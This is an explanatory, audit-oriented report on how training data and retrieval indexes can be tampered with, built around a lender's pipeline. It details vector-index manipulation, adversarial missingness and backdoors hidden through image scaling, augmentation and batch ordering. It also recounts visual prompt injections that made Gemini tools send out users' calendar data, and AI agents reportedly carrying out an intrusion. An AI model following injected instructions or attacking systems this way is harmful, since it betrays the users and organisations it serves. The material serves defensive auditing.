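Some systems search documents by meaning. Suppose the lender's staff use an assistant that answers questions about lending policy. Software called an embedding model turns each policy document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents a direction. Similar texts get similar directions. The assistant also turns each question into a vector, finds the documents whose vectors are at the smallest angles to it, and gives those documents to a language model, which writes the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

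The vectors are stored in an index, separate from the documents. Someone who edits the index can make the assistant retrieve the wrong policy without changing any of the documents the lender approved.

An auditor can look for tampered vectors by recomputing each vector from its document and comparing it with the stored one. The two rarely match exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently and many databases compress vectors to save space, so the auditor has to accept small differences. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) measures how much this tolerance helps an attacker.

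Say a question lies 30° from the current policy and 35° from an outdated one. The assistant retrieves the current policy by a margin of 5°. If the auditor accepts differences of up to 6°, an attacker can turn the outdated policy's vector 6° towards the question. It is now only 29° away, so it comes first, and it still passes the audit. In general, the attack works when

θ_c − θ_g < α

where θ_g is the question's angle to the correct document, θ_c is its angle to the closest wrong one, and α is the largest difference that the audit accepts.

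The margins were small. On a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, half the margins were under 5.2° with one embedding model and under 7.4° with another. An audit that accepted differences of about 2.6° left 25% of questions open to attack with the first model and 17% with the second, counting only questions for which the system had originally ranked the right passage first.

Compression made tampering much harder to detect. In an index of 57,638 financial documents, one common compression method shifted some untampered vectors by as much as 38°, so the audit had to accept changes of that size. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis then altered one stored vector for each of 60 questions. All 60 altered vectors passed the audit, and the attacker's chosen document ranked first for 25% of the questions. A stricter check, which recomputes the compressed values and replaces the stored ones,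 caught all 60.

A separate test measured the effect on a small language model's answers. The attacker added a note claiming that the requested information wasn't in the collection, and gave it a misleading vector. When the audit accepted differences of about 25°, correct answers fell from 75% to 39%, mostly because the model refused to answer. When the audit accepted only 2.6°, correct answers fell only to 74%. A tight limit can therefore stop an attacker from promoting an unrelated note, but many questions remain vulnerable to a swap between similar documents.

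Choosing another type of index may not prevent attacks that use malicious vectors. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) found that such an attack worked about equally well on three indexes that take shortcuts to search faster and on one that compares the question with every vector. One of the faster designs, HNSW, follows links from one vector to another and compares the question only with the vectors it reaches. Damaged links could therefore hide a document even if its vector were correct. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) lists Elasticsearch and Azure AI Search among the products that use HNSW.

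The lender's auditor should check who can access the index files as well as who can log in to the database. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports extracting vectors by reading index files on disk, bypassing the database's query interface and its defences. The study covered only reading the files, but someone with write access might be able to alter vectors in the same way.

The text can also change after a correct search. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) considers an attacker who rewrites passages between retrieval and the language model, for instance in a compromised cache (a temporary store of recent results). Checking the index won't reveal this change, so the auditor also has to compare the text the model received with the approved document.

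### Exposed data and altered data

Most public incidents show only that somebody could have changed data. The Microsoft link is one example, since neither Wiz nor Microsoft reported any altered files. Another involved Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recounts that in February 2026 an AI agent run by the security firm CodeWall got full read and write access to Lilli's production database. The agent used SQL injection, which means sending database commands through a field meant for ordinary input. It could have changed records, but the account doesn't describe any changes.

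OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) records hundreds of language model servers and vector databases that leaked company and personal data. Strangers could read this data, but that doesn't prove they could also change it.

In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's processing software run the attacker's code, then used that access to collect credentials and move through internal systems. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms unauthorised access to some internal datasets. It reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but doesn't say whether the attacker altered the internal ones.

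This incident also adds loading-script authors to the lender's list of people who could change its data. If an analyst downloads a public dataset that comes with its own loading script, the script's author can run code with the analyst's permissions, which may include editing the loan table.

Confirmed alterations are much rarer. Carlini and colleagues searched two link-based datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M. Its new owner, who had bought it for profit, returned an advertisement for every image request. This changed what the dataset delivered, but nothing suggested that the owner meant to influence a model. About 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed since release, but the researchers found nothing malicious in the few thousand domains they sampled.

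None of these sources documents a malicious change to a stored training dataset. Such changes may be rare, but they are also hard to prove without a clean copy from before the exposure. The Microsoft link was open for about three years, so a month of nightly backups would not have gone back far enough.

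## Examining the preparation of tables

Suppose a lender runs a nightly script that turns stored loan records into the numbers a model trains on. Someone can distort the result by editing the script, or by altering a few of the stored rows it uses to calculate its settings. An auditor can look for either kind of tampering by comparing each operation's input rows with its output rows and checking the settings the script used that night.

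### Schema and units

The script first looks up each column's type, unit and valid range in the schema. If someone changes the schema to label monthly incomes as yearly, the script stops multiplying them by 12. A borrower who earns 3,000 a month then appears to earn 3,000 a year instead of 36,000, and the current model will probably refuse applicants like her.

If a whole column gives monthly incomes instead of annual ones, retraining can repair much of the damage, because the algorithm can make the weight on income twelve times as large. This doesn't work if only some rows are monthly, since no single weight suits both units. An auditor can find such a mixture by plotting incomes separately for each supplier and month and looking for a cluster at a twelfth of the usual level.

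An attacker could tamper less noticeably by changing the range of values that a preparation script treats as valid. Many scripts blank any value outside this range, so lowering the maximum income from 200,000 to 45,000 would erase every higher income from the prepared table while leaving the stored originals intact. The auditor would see a jump in blanks and no prepared income above 45,000.

MITRE's *CAPEC-271*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, rates schema poisoning as unlikely but severe and lists incomplete data among its effects. The rating covers software in general, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers target training tables this way.

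### Joins

A join combines two tables by matching rows on a shared key. The lender joins loans to repayments by loan number, and an inner join discards any loan without a match. Someone with write access to the repayment system can therefore remove a loan from training by changing its number there. Doing this to 300 repaid loans in group B would lower the group's repayment rate in the training data from 60% (1,200 of 2,000) to 52.9% (900 of 1,700), while the loan table would still hold all 10,000 rows. A left join keeps unmatched loans but leaves their labels blank, so the script would normally drop them later.

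A repeated key has the opposite effect. If the repayment system holds two entries for one loan number, the join returns that loan twice, and it counts double in training. The auditor should count the rows before and after the join, the unmatched keys and the repeated keys. The auditor should make these counts for each group, because 300 loans are 3% of the table but 15% of group B.

### Duplicates and outliers

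To remove duplicates, a script looks for rows that match on certain columns and keeps one of them, often the most recent. This rule can let an attacker who can only add rows replace existing ones. The attacker adds a row with an existing loan number, a later date and a different label, and the script deletes the true row as out of date. The auditor should have the script save every row it deletes, so that somebody can compare the deleted row with the one kept.

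Outlier removal deletes extreme values, often those more than three standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread. If the lender's incomes have a mean of 45,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, the upper cut-off is 105,000. Changing one average income to 20,000,000 raises the standard deviation to about 200,500 and the cut-off to about 649,000. The script deletes the 20,000,000 but keeps false incomes of 500,000 that it would otherwise have removed. Because the altered row is missing from the prepared table, the auditor has to check the deletions and the cut-off. The auditor also has to count deletions by group, since even a cut-off that nobody has manipulated can remove more of one group than another.

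### Filling missing values

A script can handle missing values by dropping every row that has one (complete-case analysis) or by filling them in (imputation). The filled value may be the column's mean or median, or a prediction from the other columns. *Missing value imputation with adversarial random forests* (2025) notes that filling each gap with a single value tends to understate the uncertainty of later estimates.

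Whether a method for handling missing values is safe depends on why the values are missing. Gaps may be unrelated to the data, as when a scanner occasionally fails. They may depend only on recorded information, as when one branch often skips the income field and the table records the branch. The difficult case is "missing not at random", where the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, as when high earners decline to state their income. Standard methods can then give biased results, and the recorded data generally can't show why the values are missing.

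An attacker can create this case deliberately. Suppose half of group B's 2,000 borrowers earn 30,000 and half earn 50,000, and the script fills gaps with the group mean. Deleting 500 of the higher incomes lowers that mean from 40,000 to about 36,667, because 1,000 low incomes and only 500 high ones remain. The script then writes 36,667 into the 500 gaps, so those borrowers appear to earn 13,333 less than they do, although the attacker wrote no false value.

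An attacker who also chooses the gaps by label can hide a relationship altogether. Say 500 of the 1,000 lower earners repaid, and 700 of the 1,000 higher earners. If the attacker hides the incomes of 400 higher earners who repaid, 600 higher earners remain visible, of whom 300 repaid. The visible repayment rate is now 50% at both income levels, so income looks useless as a predictor. Filling the gaps with the mean doesn't help, because a straight line fitted to all 2,000 rows is still flat.

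### Adversarial missingness

Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023), in *Deception by Omission*, introduced a kind of attack they called adversarial missingness. Their attacker can't add or change records because the source has signed them cryptographically, but can withhold some of the values. With a signature on each value, the recipient can verify that the values they receive are genuine, but not that they have received all of them.

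The 2023 attacks targeted software that infers which variables cause which and draws each causal link as an arrow. In a simulation with three variables and 1,000 rows, the attacker removed a chosen arrow in every trial by hiding 27% of all values, while hiding the same amount at random never removed it. Results on 853 rows of real biological data were less clear. The attack succeeded in 70% to 95% of trials against one family of algorithms, compared with 15% to 50% for random hiding, but another algorithm lost the arrow in every trial whether values were hidden by the attacker or at random.

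Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, moved on to ordinary prediction models. Their attacker sees the full training data, knows what type of model the victim will fit and how the victim handles gaps, and wants one important feature to look irrelevant. Trying every combination of gaps is impossible, so the attacker trains a small neural network to give each row a probability of losing its value. Each round of training has four steps:

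1. Estimate the model that the victim would fit, given the current probabilities.
2. Measure how far that model is from the one the attacker wants.
3. Add a penalty for the share of values hidden.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the total.

Probabilities make the problem solvable because they can change gradually. For a victim who drops incomplete rows, the loss to minimise becomes approximately

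Σ pᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

where ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on row i with weights w, and pᵢ is the probability that the row stays complete. In the lender example, hiding 400 of the 700 repaid high-income loans is, on average, like counting each of the 700 at three-sevenths of its normal weight.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the p-value averaged above 0.05 over 20 trials. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the observed one if the feature had no real effect. The table shows attacks on mean filling, except for the diabetes data, where the victim dropped incomplete rows. The error figures are relative, and lower is better.

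| Dataset and target feature | Target values hidden | p-value after attack | p-value after random hiding | Test result, complete data | Test result after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, median income | 18.1% | 0.791 | below 0.001 | error 0.42 | error 0.59 |
| Wine quality, alcohol | 5.5% | 0.811 | below 0.001 | 72.4% accurate | 72.1% accurate |
| German credit, instalment rate | 4.5% | 0.869 | below 0.001 | 80% accurate | 78% accurate |
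| Diabetes, sex | 12.5% | 0.830 | 0.004 | error 0.54 | error 0.56 |

The German credit result is closest to the lender's situation. The training set had about 900 loans, so hiding roughly 40 instalment rates was enough to make the feature look irrelevant, and accuracy fell by only two percentage points. The loss of accuracy was much easier to notice on the housing data.

Attacks on mean filling required hiding the least data. When the victim deleted incomplete rows from the housing data, the attacker had to hide 40.2% of the incomes, a gap that most auditors would question. Attacks designed for mean filling often failed against other methods, but those designed for row deletion usually worked against mean filling too. MICE, which repeatedly predicts each incomplete column from the others, was the most resistant method. It protected the target feature in the housing and wine data but not in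 the German credit or diabetes data. Koyuncu and colleagues used only one set of MICE predictions, and say that pooling several might weaken the attack.

They also tried two defences that score rows against clean validation data and discard the least useful. On the housing data, discarding 30% of the rows made income significant again, but the model's weights were still six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to the true weights. On the wine data, the defence failed even after discarding half the rows.

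Later work needs less knowledge of the victim's model. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for harmful patterns of missing values by repeatedly running the whole preparation and training process and measuring the resulting AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Hiding less than 10% of one column cut AUC by more than 0.05 for most of the filling and cleaning methods. On a set of diabetes records, with an error budget of 30%, a pattern found by the search cut the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.95 to 0.36. Patterns that other researchers had written by hand cut it to 0.87. Unlike the handwritten patterns, the search could use the label to choose which values to hide.

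Erasing values can do as much harm as falsifying them. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (Diakonikolas et al., 2025) compares an attacker who erases a share of each column with one who replaces the same share with any values they choose. The best achievable error is the same in both cases, up to a constant factor, even though the analyst can see which values were erased. As features are added, the share of each column an attacker must erase to make useful estimates impossible shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of features. The proof assumes that features are independent and normally distributed, which isn't true of a loan table, so the lender can't use the result to set a safe limit.

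Non-random gaps in a table are weak evidence of an attack, because gaps usually aren't random even when nobody has tampered with the data. Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns, and in 91% of those columns they could use the other columns to predict accurately which values were missing. A change over time is a better sign. An auditor can compare the share of blanks by group, label and month, and check any new blanks against the original applications or an older backup.

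### Encoding categories

One-hot encoding allows exactly one 1 in the set of columns for each categorical feature. A row with two employment statuses is therefore easy to catch, but a capable attacker will follow the rule. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that follows this rule when injecting rows into the training data of a model that predicts a number. Earlier attacks had treated categories as ordinary numbers and rounded them afterwards. Choosing valid categories from the start caused larger errors.

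Other encodings use a lookup table, such as 1 for employed and 2 for retired. If someone swaps the two codes before training, the model learns the swapped meanings, and its predictions change little. If someone swaps them only in the code that handles new applications, the model treats every retired applicant as employed. The auditor should compare the lookup table saved with the model to the one in live use.

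An encoding can also depend on how common each category is. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, use the formula

code = (count of the commonest category − count of this category) / (count of the commonest category − 1)

and a small adjustment for ties. Suppose the lender has 6,000 employed, 2,500 self-employed and 1,500 retired borrowers. The code for self-employed is 0.583. If someone relabels 1,000 employed borrowers as self-employed, the code drops to 0.300, including for the 2,500 people whose rows nobody touched.

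Tajalli and colleagues plant a backdoor by converting categories to numbers, calculating one set of changes that pushes a row towards the attacker's chosen answer, and applying it to some training rows. They keep every result between the column's lowest and highest values, so checking that each value is within its valid range wouldn't reveal the attack. They then turn the numbers back into category names so that the victim can use any encoding. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time and got past common outlier detectors.

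### Scaling

Scaling to the range 0 to 1 uses the lowest and highest values in the column:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

When incomes range from 0 to 200,000, min-max scaling turns an income of 40,000 into 0.20 and one of 60,000 into 0.30, a gap of 0.10. If someone changes one income to 20,000,000, the same two incomes become 0.002 and 0.003, and the gap shrinks to 0.001.

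The damage depends on the model. A decision tree splits rows at thresholds, so it's largely unaffected as long as the order of incomes stays the same. A linear model could compensate with a weight 100 times as large, but many training algorithms penalise large weights, so the model may underuse income. Income would have almost no effect on models that compare borrowers by distance.

Standardisation, another common method, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In the earlier example, the outlier would shrink the standardised gap between incomes of 40,000 and 60,000 from 1.0 to about 0.1. For either method, the auditor should read the saved minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, because a maximum income of 20,000,000 is much easier to spot in a list of settings than among 10,000 rows.

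### Whole-table and per-row statistics

Dividing a borrower's monthly repayment by her income uses only her own row, so her result stays the same if someone falsifies another borrower's income. Scaling her income to the range 0 to 1 also uses the column's minimum and maximum, which come from the whole table. The first calculation has the form f(xᵢ) and the second has the form f(xᵢ, s(D)), where xᵢ is her row and s(D) is a statistic calculated from all the rows D. An attacker who changes s(D) changes the prepared version of every row that uses it.

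Some statistics are much easier to move than others. One false row can push a maximum as high as the attacker likes. Changing one value moves a mean by the size of the change divided by the number of rows, so raising one typical income to 20,000,000 adds about 2,000 to the mean of 10,000 incomes. An attacker needs to control about half the rows to push a median beyond any limit.

A poisoning budget that counts altered rows therefore understates the effect of attacks on whole-table statistics. The lender should also calculate these statistics from the training rows alone. Otherwise, one false income will distort the training and test rows in the same way, and the test score may not reveal the distortion.

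Per-row operations limit the effect of a false row, but not of a false setting such as a wrong currency rate.

### Mismatches between training and live use

A model's weights work properly only on data prepared the same way as the training data. If the model learned that a scaled income of 0.30 means 60,000, the live code has to turn 60,000 into 0.30. Suppose the script recalculates the maximum income used for scaling every night, but the lender retrains the model monthly. One false income of 20,000,000 would then make the next day's applicants look as if they earned almost nothing, and the error would last until somebody corrected the maximum or retrained the model.

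Live code that calculates statistics from each batch of applications is even more exposed. An applicant with no access to the lender's systems could lower the scaled income of everyone else in the batch by claiming an income of 20,000,000.

Missing values also cause mismatches between training and live data. The training script might fill a missing income with the group mean while the live code fills it with zero. Even with identical code, the reasons for gaps can change. If the lender makes income a compulsory field, its old records will have gaps that new applications don't. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) points out that values may be missing only in training, and that most filling methods ignore when or how gaps arise.

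An auditor can find many of these faults by running some original training records through the live code and comparing the output with the prepared rows saved at training. Any difference beyond rounding needs an explanation. The sample should include blanks, rare categories and extreme values, because two versions of the code may give the same output for ordinary rows and differ only on those.

### Remedies and their costs

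Medians resist extreme values but can be worse than means for filling in missing values. Group B has 1,000 incomes of 30,000 and 1,000 of 50,000, so its median is 40,000. Deleting one of the higher incomes lowers the median to 30,000, while the mean falls by only about 5. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, median filling did worse than mean filling every time. They explain that in a yes/no column, a modest number of missing values can switch the median from one answer to the other.

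More elaborate methods of filling in missing values help somewhat. In one of the tests, with up to half the rows affected, AUC fell to 0.39 with mean filling and 0.36 with median filling, but only to 0.67 when the script filled each gap from the most similar rows. An AUC of 0.67 still indicates a poor model, and filling from similar rows takes more computation and is harder for an auditor to check by hand.

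The lender could instead add a column that marks which incomes were blank, so the model can treat filled values differently. But this lets an attacker influence what the model learns from blanks. In the earlier example, all 400 hidden incomes belonged to people who repaid. A model trained on those rows could learn to associate a blank income with repayment, and an applicant could exploit this by leaving the field empty.

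Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit, and fixed scaling constants replace the table's own minimum and maximum with numbers that someone has chosen and recorded. The two methods work best together. For example, if incomes are clipped to between 0 and 200,000 and scaled with the same constants, a false income of 20,000,000 becomes 1 and doesn't affect the scaled values in other rows.

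| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Median instead of mean | One extreme value shifting the result | Can jump when a few values disappear from a column with two clusters |
| Filling from similar rows | Some of the damage from chosen gaps | More computation, harder to check |
| Column marking blanks | Filled values passing as real ones | The model may learn a false meaning for blanks |
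| Clipping at a fixed limit | Extreme values entering the table | Treats genuine incomes of 300,000 and 900,000 as equal |
| Clipping at the 99th percentile | The same, with a limit that follows the data | Someone who controls just over 1% of the rows can move the limit |
| Fixed scaling constants | Any row changing how others are scaled | Go out of date with inflation or new products, and someone can edit them |

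Fixed constants with clipping are the best choice for the lender's income column because they prevent the single-row attack and need little upkeep beyond a yearly review. They don't solve the problem of an attacker choosing which values to remove. The lender has to go back to the applicants' documents for those values, because no formula can recover them from the ones that remain.

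## Examining the preparation of images and text

The lender also trains a model to sort applicants' photographs of their payslips into genuine and forged. Before training, a script shrinks every photograph to the fixed size that the model accepts, such as 224 by 224 pixels for VGG19, a widely used image model. Some methods of shrinking an image ignore most of its pixels. Someone who knows which pixels the method uses can alter them to change what the model learns, while the stored photograph still looks normal.

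### How an image-scaling attack works

*Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced the image-scaling attack, in which a picture turns into a different one when software shrinks it. The attack misled image services run by Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent.

Suppose the script reduces a payslip photograph from 1,200 by 1,200 pixels to 240 by 240. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, copies one pixel from each block of 5 by 5 and ignores the other 24. The 57,600 copied pixels make up 4% of the photograph's 1,440,000. An attacker who replaces them with the pixels of another picture controls the entire result without changing the other 96%.

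Other methods blend several neighbouring pixels into each new one. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give an upper limit on r, the share of pixels that a method reads:

r ≤ (σₕ σᵥ) / (βₕ βᵥ)

Here β is the ratio of the old size to the new one, σ is the width in pixels of the area that the method blends, and the subscripts mean horizontal and vertical. For the payslip, β is 5 in both directions. In bilinear scaling σ is often 2, which gives a limit of 16%, and in bicubic scaling it is often 4, which gives 64%. The true share can be lower. When the ratio is an odd whole number, OpenCV and TensorFlow, two common software libraries, effectively use nearest-neighbour scaling, so at a ratio of 5 the attacker may again need only 4%.

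The attacker can also start with a larger photograph. At 2,400 by 2,400 pixels, the three limits drop to 1%, 4% and 16%.

To build the altered image, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to a source image S that makes the scaled result match a target image T:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The first expression is the sum of the squared pixel changes. The second keeps the difference between each pixel of the scaled image and the same pixel of the target below a small tolerance ε. Every altered pixel must also stay within the valid range, usually 0 to 255. Libraries normally shrink an image horizontally and then vertically, so the attacker can work backwards through the two steps and solve a small problem for each column and row.

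An attack succeeds if the scaled image matches the target and the full-size image still looks like the source to a person. The first condition would be trivial to meet without the second, because the attacker could overwrite the source.

The calculation requires the scaling method and the final size, but no knowledge of the model. An employee could read both settings in the lender's script. An outsider could try the few common combinations, or infer the settings by sending test images to the finished system.

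Quiring and colleagues showed altered images to 36 people. When the images targeted scaling in OpenCV or TensorFlow, participants missed most of the alterations once the scaling ratio passed 5. They always noticed the hidden picture when the images targeted the bilinear and bicubic methods of the Pillow library.

### Hiding poisoned training images

A backdoor usually leaves visible evidence in the training data, such as the same small square in hundreds of pictures. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used scaling to hide that evidence. They trained on 40,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They enlarged the pictures to 256 by 256 pixels so that the training script would have to shrink them back to 32 by 32.

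The trigger was a black square in the lower left corner. Altering 5% of the training data made the model give the attacker's chosen answer almost every time the square appeared, while barely changing its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Hiding the square with a scaling attack worked just as well as leaving it visible. At full size, the hidden square looked like a patch of odd noise, which a person checking quickly could miss.

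This attack also changed the labels of the altered pictures, so an auditor could still notice a ship labelled as a cat. Another version leaves the correct labels in place. The attacker picks one picture that the model should later get wrong, say of a particular dog, and blends it at 30% strength into pictures of cats. The model gradually learns to call that dog a cat. The faint dog is normally visible in the training pictures, but Quiring and Rieck found that hiding it with image scaling made it unnoticeable even on close inspection, and the attack worked only slightly less often.

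*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how the same trick could hide false labels in face recognition. The attacker hides pictures of various people in black-framed glasses inside photographs of an administrator. A person checking the data sees correctly labelled photographs of the administrator, but the model receives the hidden pictures with the same label and learns to admit anyone who wears such glasses.

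### Preventing scaling attacks

The lender can switch to area scaling, which averages every pixel in each block. In a block of 25, changing one pixel from black to white moves the average by only about 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Quiring and colleagues designed attacks against area scaling and always produced the scaled image they wanted. But they typically had to change around half the pixels, and never fewer than 28%, so the hidden picture was visible every time.

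Averaging is slower than nearest neighbour and can blur details that the model needs. It also leaves traces of the attacker's pixels in the result. In the tests, these traces were too weak to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer, but they sometimes stopped it from giving the correct answer.

Defenders can remove the traces of an attack by reconstructing the pixels that the scaling method uses, since they know which ones these are. A filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of those around it, excluding any others that the method uses. With this filter, the model recovered its original prediction for at least 99.6% of altered images. A faster version that copies a random neighbour managed 88% to 98%, and did about as badly on unaltered images. An attacker who knew about the median filter had to change roughly 40% of the pixels around each pixel that the scaling method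 uses to get past it, and changing 20% already left obvious marks.

Area scaling is the simpler choice for the lender's payslips if small print remains readable. Reconstruction makes more sense when the scaling method has to stay, for instance because an existing model depends on it.

Neither defence can preserve everything in a photograph. If someone brightens one pixel in a block and darkens another by the same amount, the block's average stays the same. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of cancellation to build pairs of images that have opposite correct answers but become bit-for-bit identical after resizing. The method could produce such pairs for 17 of the 20 image-processing configurations examined, and averaging all the pixels did not rule them out.

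Cakiroglu and colleagues built the pairs to test models, not to attack training data, but the result also matters for labelling. If a payslip's only sign of forgery disappears during scaling, a person looking at the full photograph will correctly label it "forged", but the model will receive that label with a copy that looks genuine. People who label or audit pictures should therefore see the scaled copy next to the original. This would also reveal the black square and, in most cases, the wrong face.

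### Detecting altered images

Prevention repairs the training data without showing that it needed repair. An auditor checking the store for tampering therefore has to look for altered images, and early methods of finding them were unreliable. One method that Quiring and Rieck tested compares the brightness of an image with that of a copy that has been shrunk and enlarged again. When set to give false alarms on 1% of clean pictures, it detected 94.5% of the blended ones, but it failed to detect the black squares. Quiring and Rieck then adjusted the hidden picture's brightness to match that of the visible one, and the method detected far fewer of the blended pictures.

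In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) compared frequency and spatial methods for detecting these attacks. Frequency methods use a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The regular spacing of the altered pixels appears as bright peaks at positions the defender can calculate in advance. Spatial methods repair or rescale the image and measure how much it changes. In the main tests, half the images were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

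| Method | Accuracy, whole picture hidden | Accuracy, small square hidden | Accuracy after the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the expected peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% | 63.1% whole picture, 48.5% square |
| Distance from the expected peaks | 100% | 81.0% | 61.9% whole picture, 33.0% square |
| Median repair of the whole image | 99.8% | 50.2% | Not retested |
| Median repair, compared patch by patch | 96.5% | 76.4% | Not retested |

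The adaptive attackers weakened the expected peaks or added false ones nearby. Weakening the peaks lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 84% when the attacker hid a whole picture, but barely lowered it when the attacker hid only a small square. Adding false peaks made the pictures duller but left the attacks about as effective as before.

The 2023 study argues that spatial methods should resist attackers who adapt, because fooling these methods means changing the surrounding pixels, which spoils the disguise. This argument is fairly convincing for whole pictures, since the 2020 experiments had already attacked the median filter directly. It is weaker for small triggers, because an attacker might spread a trigger over several patches, a possibility the study mentions but didn't test.

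In 2020, Kim and colleagues reported 99.9% accuracy for their combination of methods, but they did not test it against attackers who adapted to it. In the later comparison, their method that counts frequency peaks did no better than guessing. A lender that buys a detector should ask for results against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Systems still exposed in 2025 and 2026

Whether a library is vulnerable depends on the scaling method and the library's version. Quiring and colleagues inspected OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0. For bilinear and bicubic scaling, the first two used a narrow window of fixed width. Pillow widened its window as the scaling ratio grew, except for nearest neighbour. All three also offered area scaling, which was safe. These versions are old, but the lender can easily test its own. It can paint a large image white, turn the centre pixel of each 5-by-5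 block black, and shrink the image by a factor of five. If the result is black, the method used only the centre pixels. The lender should repeat the test at other ratios, with the black pixels moved to match.

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits found that scaling attacks still worked on deployed products. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes attacks on the command-line tool, web interface and API for Google's Gemini, as well as on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant, and Genspark, an AI agent product. Each image contained written instructions that became readable only after the system shrank the image. In one demonstration, an uploaded image caused the command-line tool to send the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. The tool's settings let it act without confirmation.

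Later experiments also targeted commercial models. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, used the model's replies to refine their images and reported 84.5% success against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for images prepared without feedback. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, with text hidden in the pattern. Four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, missed the text at 512 by 512 pixels but read it in 58.75% of cases at 64 by 64 and in 6.85% at 224 by 224. When the researchers put the images on web pages used by AI agents, about 4% of attempts changed what the agent did.

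These attacks all hide instructions from a user. None alters training data, although the weakness in the scaling step is the same. The products that Trail of Bits attacked may have changed since, but its account doesn't report any fixes. Konrad Rieck of TU Braunschweig said in August 2020 that nobody had reported a real scaling attack. The 2025 incidents were the researchers' own demonstrations.

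Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the exact image that the model receives. The lender could reject photographs more than twice its model's input size in width or height. This would remove the high scaling ratios that the attack needs, but applicants would have to resize their own pictures. Other processing steps need checking too. A talk with the same title at Black Hat Europe (2025) extended the idea to audio processing and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

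### Tampering with augmentation

Many teams augment images while the model trains. Each time the code reads an image, it rotates, crops or recolours a copy at random, passes the copy to the model and then discards it. An auditor who inspects the stored files won't see these copies.

Someone who edits the augmentation code can add a trigger to a few of the augmented images and change their labels. An honest mistake can also do damage. If a lender trains a model to read handwritten digits and an engineer allows rotations of up to 180 degrees, some sixes will look like nines but keep the label "6".

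Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, planted backdoors through data augmentation without altering the original dataset. They pointed out that many teams take their augmentation code from outside libraries. One of their attacks hid the trigger in a simple image transformation, and another used a neural network that generates new variants of images. The most discreet attack chose combinations of ordinary transformations that would push the model's weights in the same direction as backdoored images would.

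To check for visible triggers, the lender can save a random sample of the augmented pictures and their labels just before they enter the model. Passing 20,000 photographs through training ten times creates 200,000 variants, so a 1% sample contains 2,000. If a tamperer had put a trigger in 5% of the variants, about 100 of the sampled pictures would contain it. Ordinary-looking combinations would pass this check. To find them, the lender would have to repeat the augmentation with a trusted copy of the library and the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), then compare the results.

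### Changing the order of training batches

A tamperer can influence a model by reordering the training data, without changing any values. Training adjusts the weights after each batch of rows, so each adjustment starts from the weights produced by the previous batches.

Take a very simple model with one weight w, its estimate of the chance that a borrower repays. It starts at 0.5. After each loan it moves halfway towards the outcome y, which is 1 for repaid and 0 for defaulted:

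new w = w + 0.5 × (y − w)

The lender has two repaid loans and two defaults. If the defaults come first, w goes from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.125, 0.5625 and finally 0.78. If the repaid loans come first, it ends at 0.22. Depending on their order, the same four rows produce a model that predicts most borrowers will repay or one that predicts few will. Smaller steps greatly reduce this effect. If w moves only a twentieth of the way each time, it ends at about 0.505 with the defaults first and 0.495 with the repaid loans first.

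Real training normally uses small steps and shuffles the rows, but *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an order chosen by an attacker can still do serious harm. The attacker reordered whole batches, moved rows between batches, or repeated some rows in place of others. An attacker who couldn't see the victim's model used a substitute, trained alongside it, to help choose the order. A single badly ordered pass through the data could slow training or undo its progress. The researchers also planted backdoors by picking clean batches whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of poisoned data. A later study by Rance and colleagues, which shares an author with this one, applied the same principle to augmentation.

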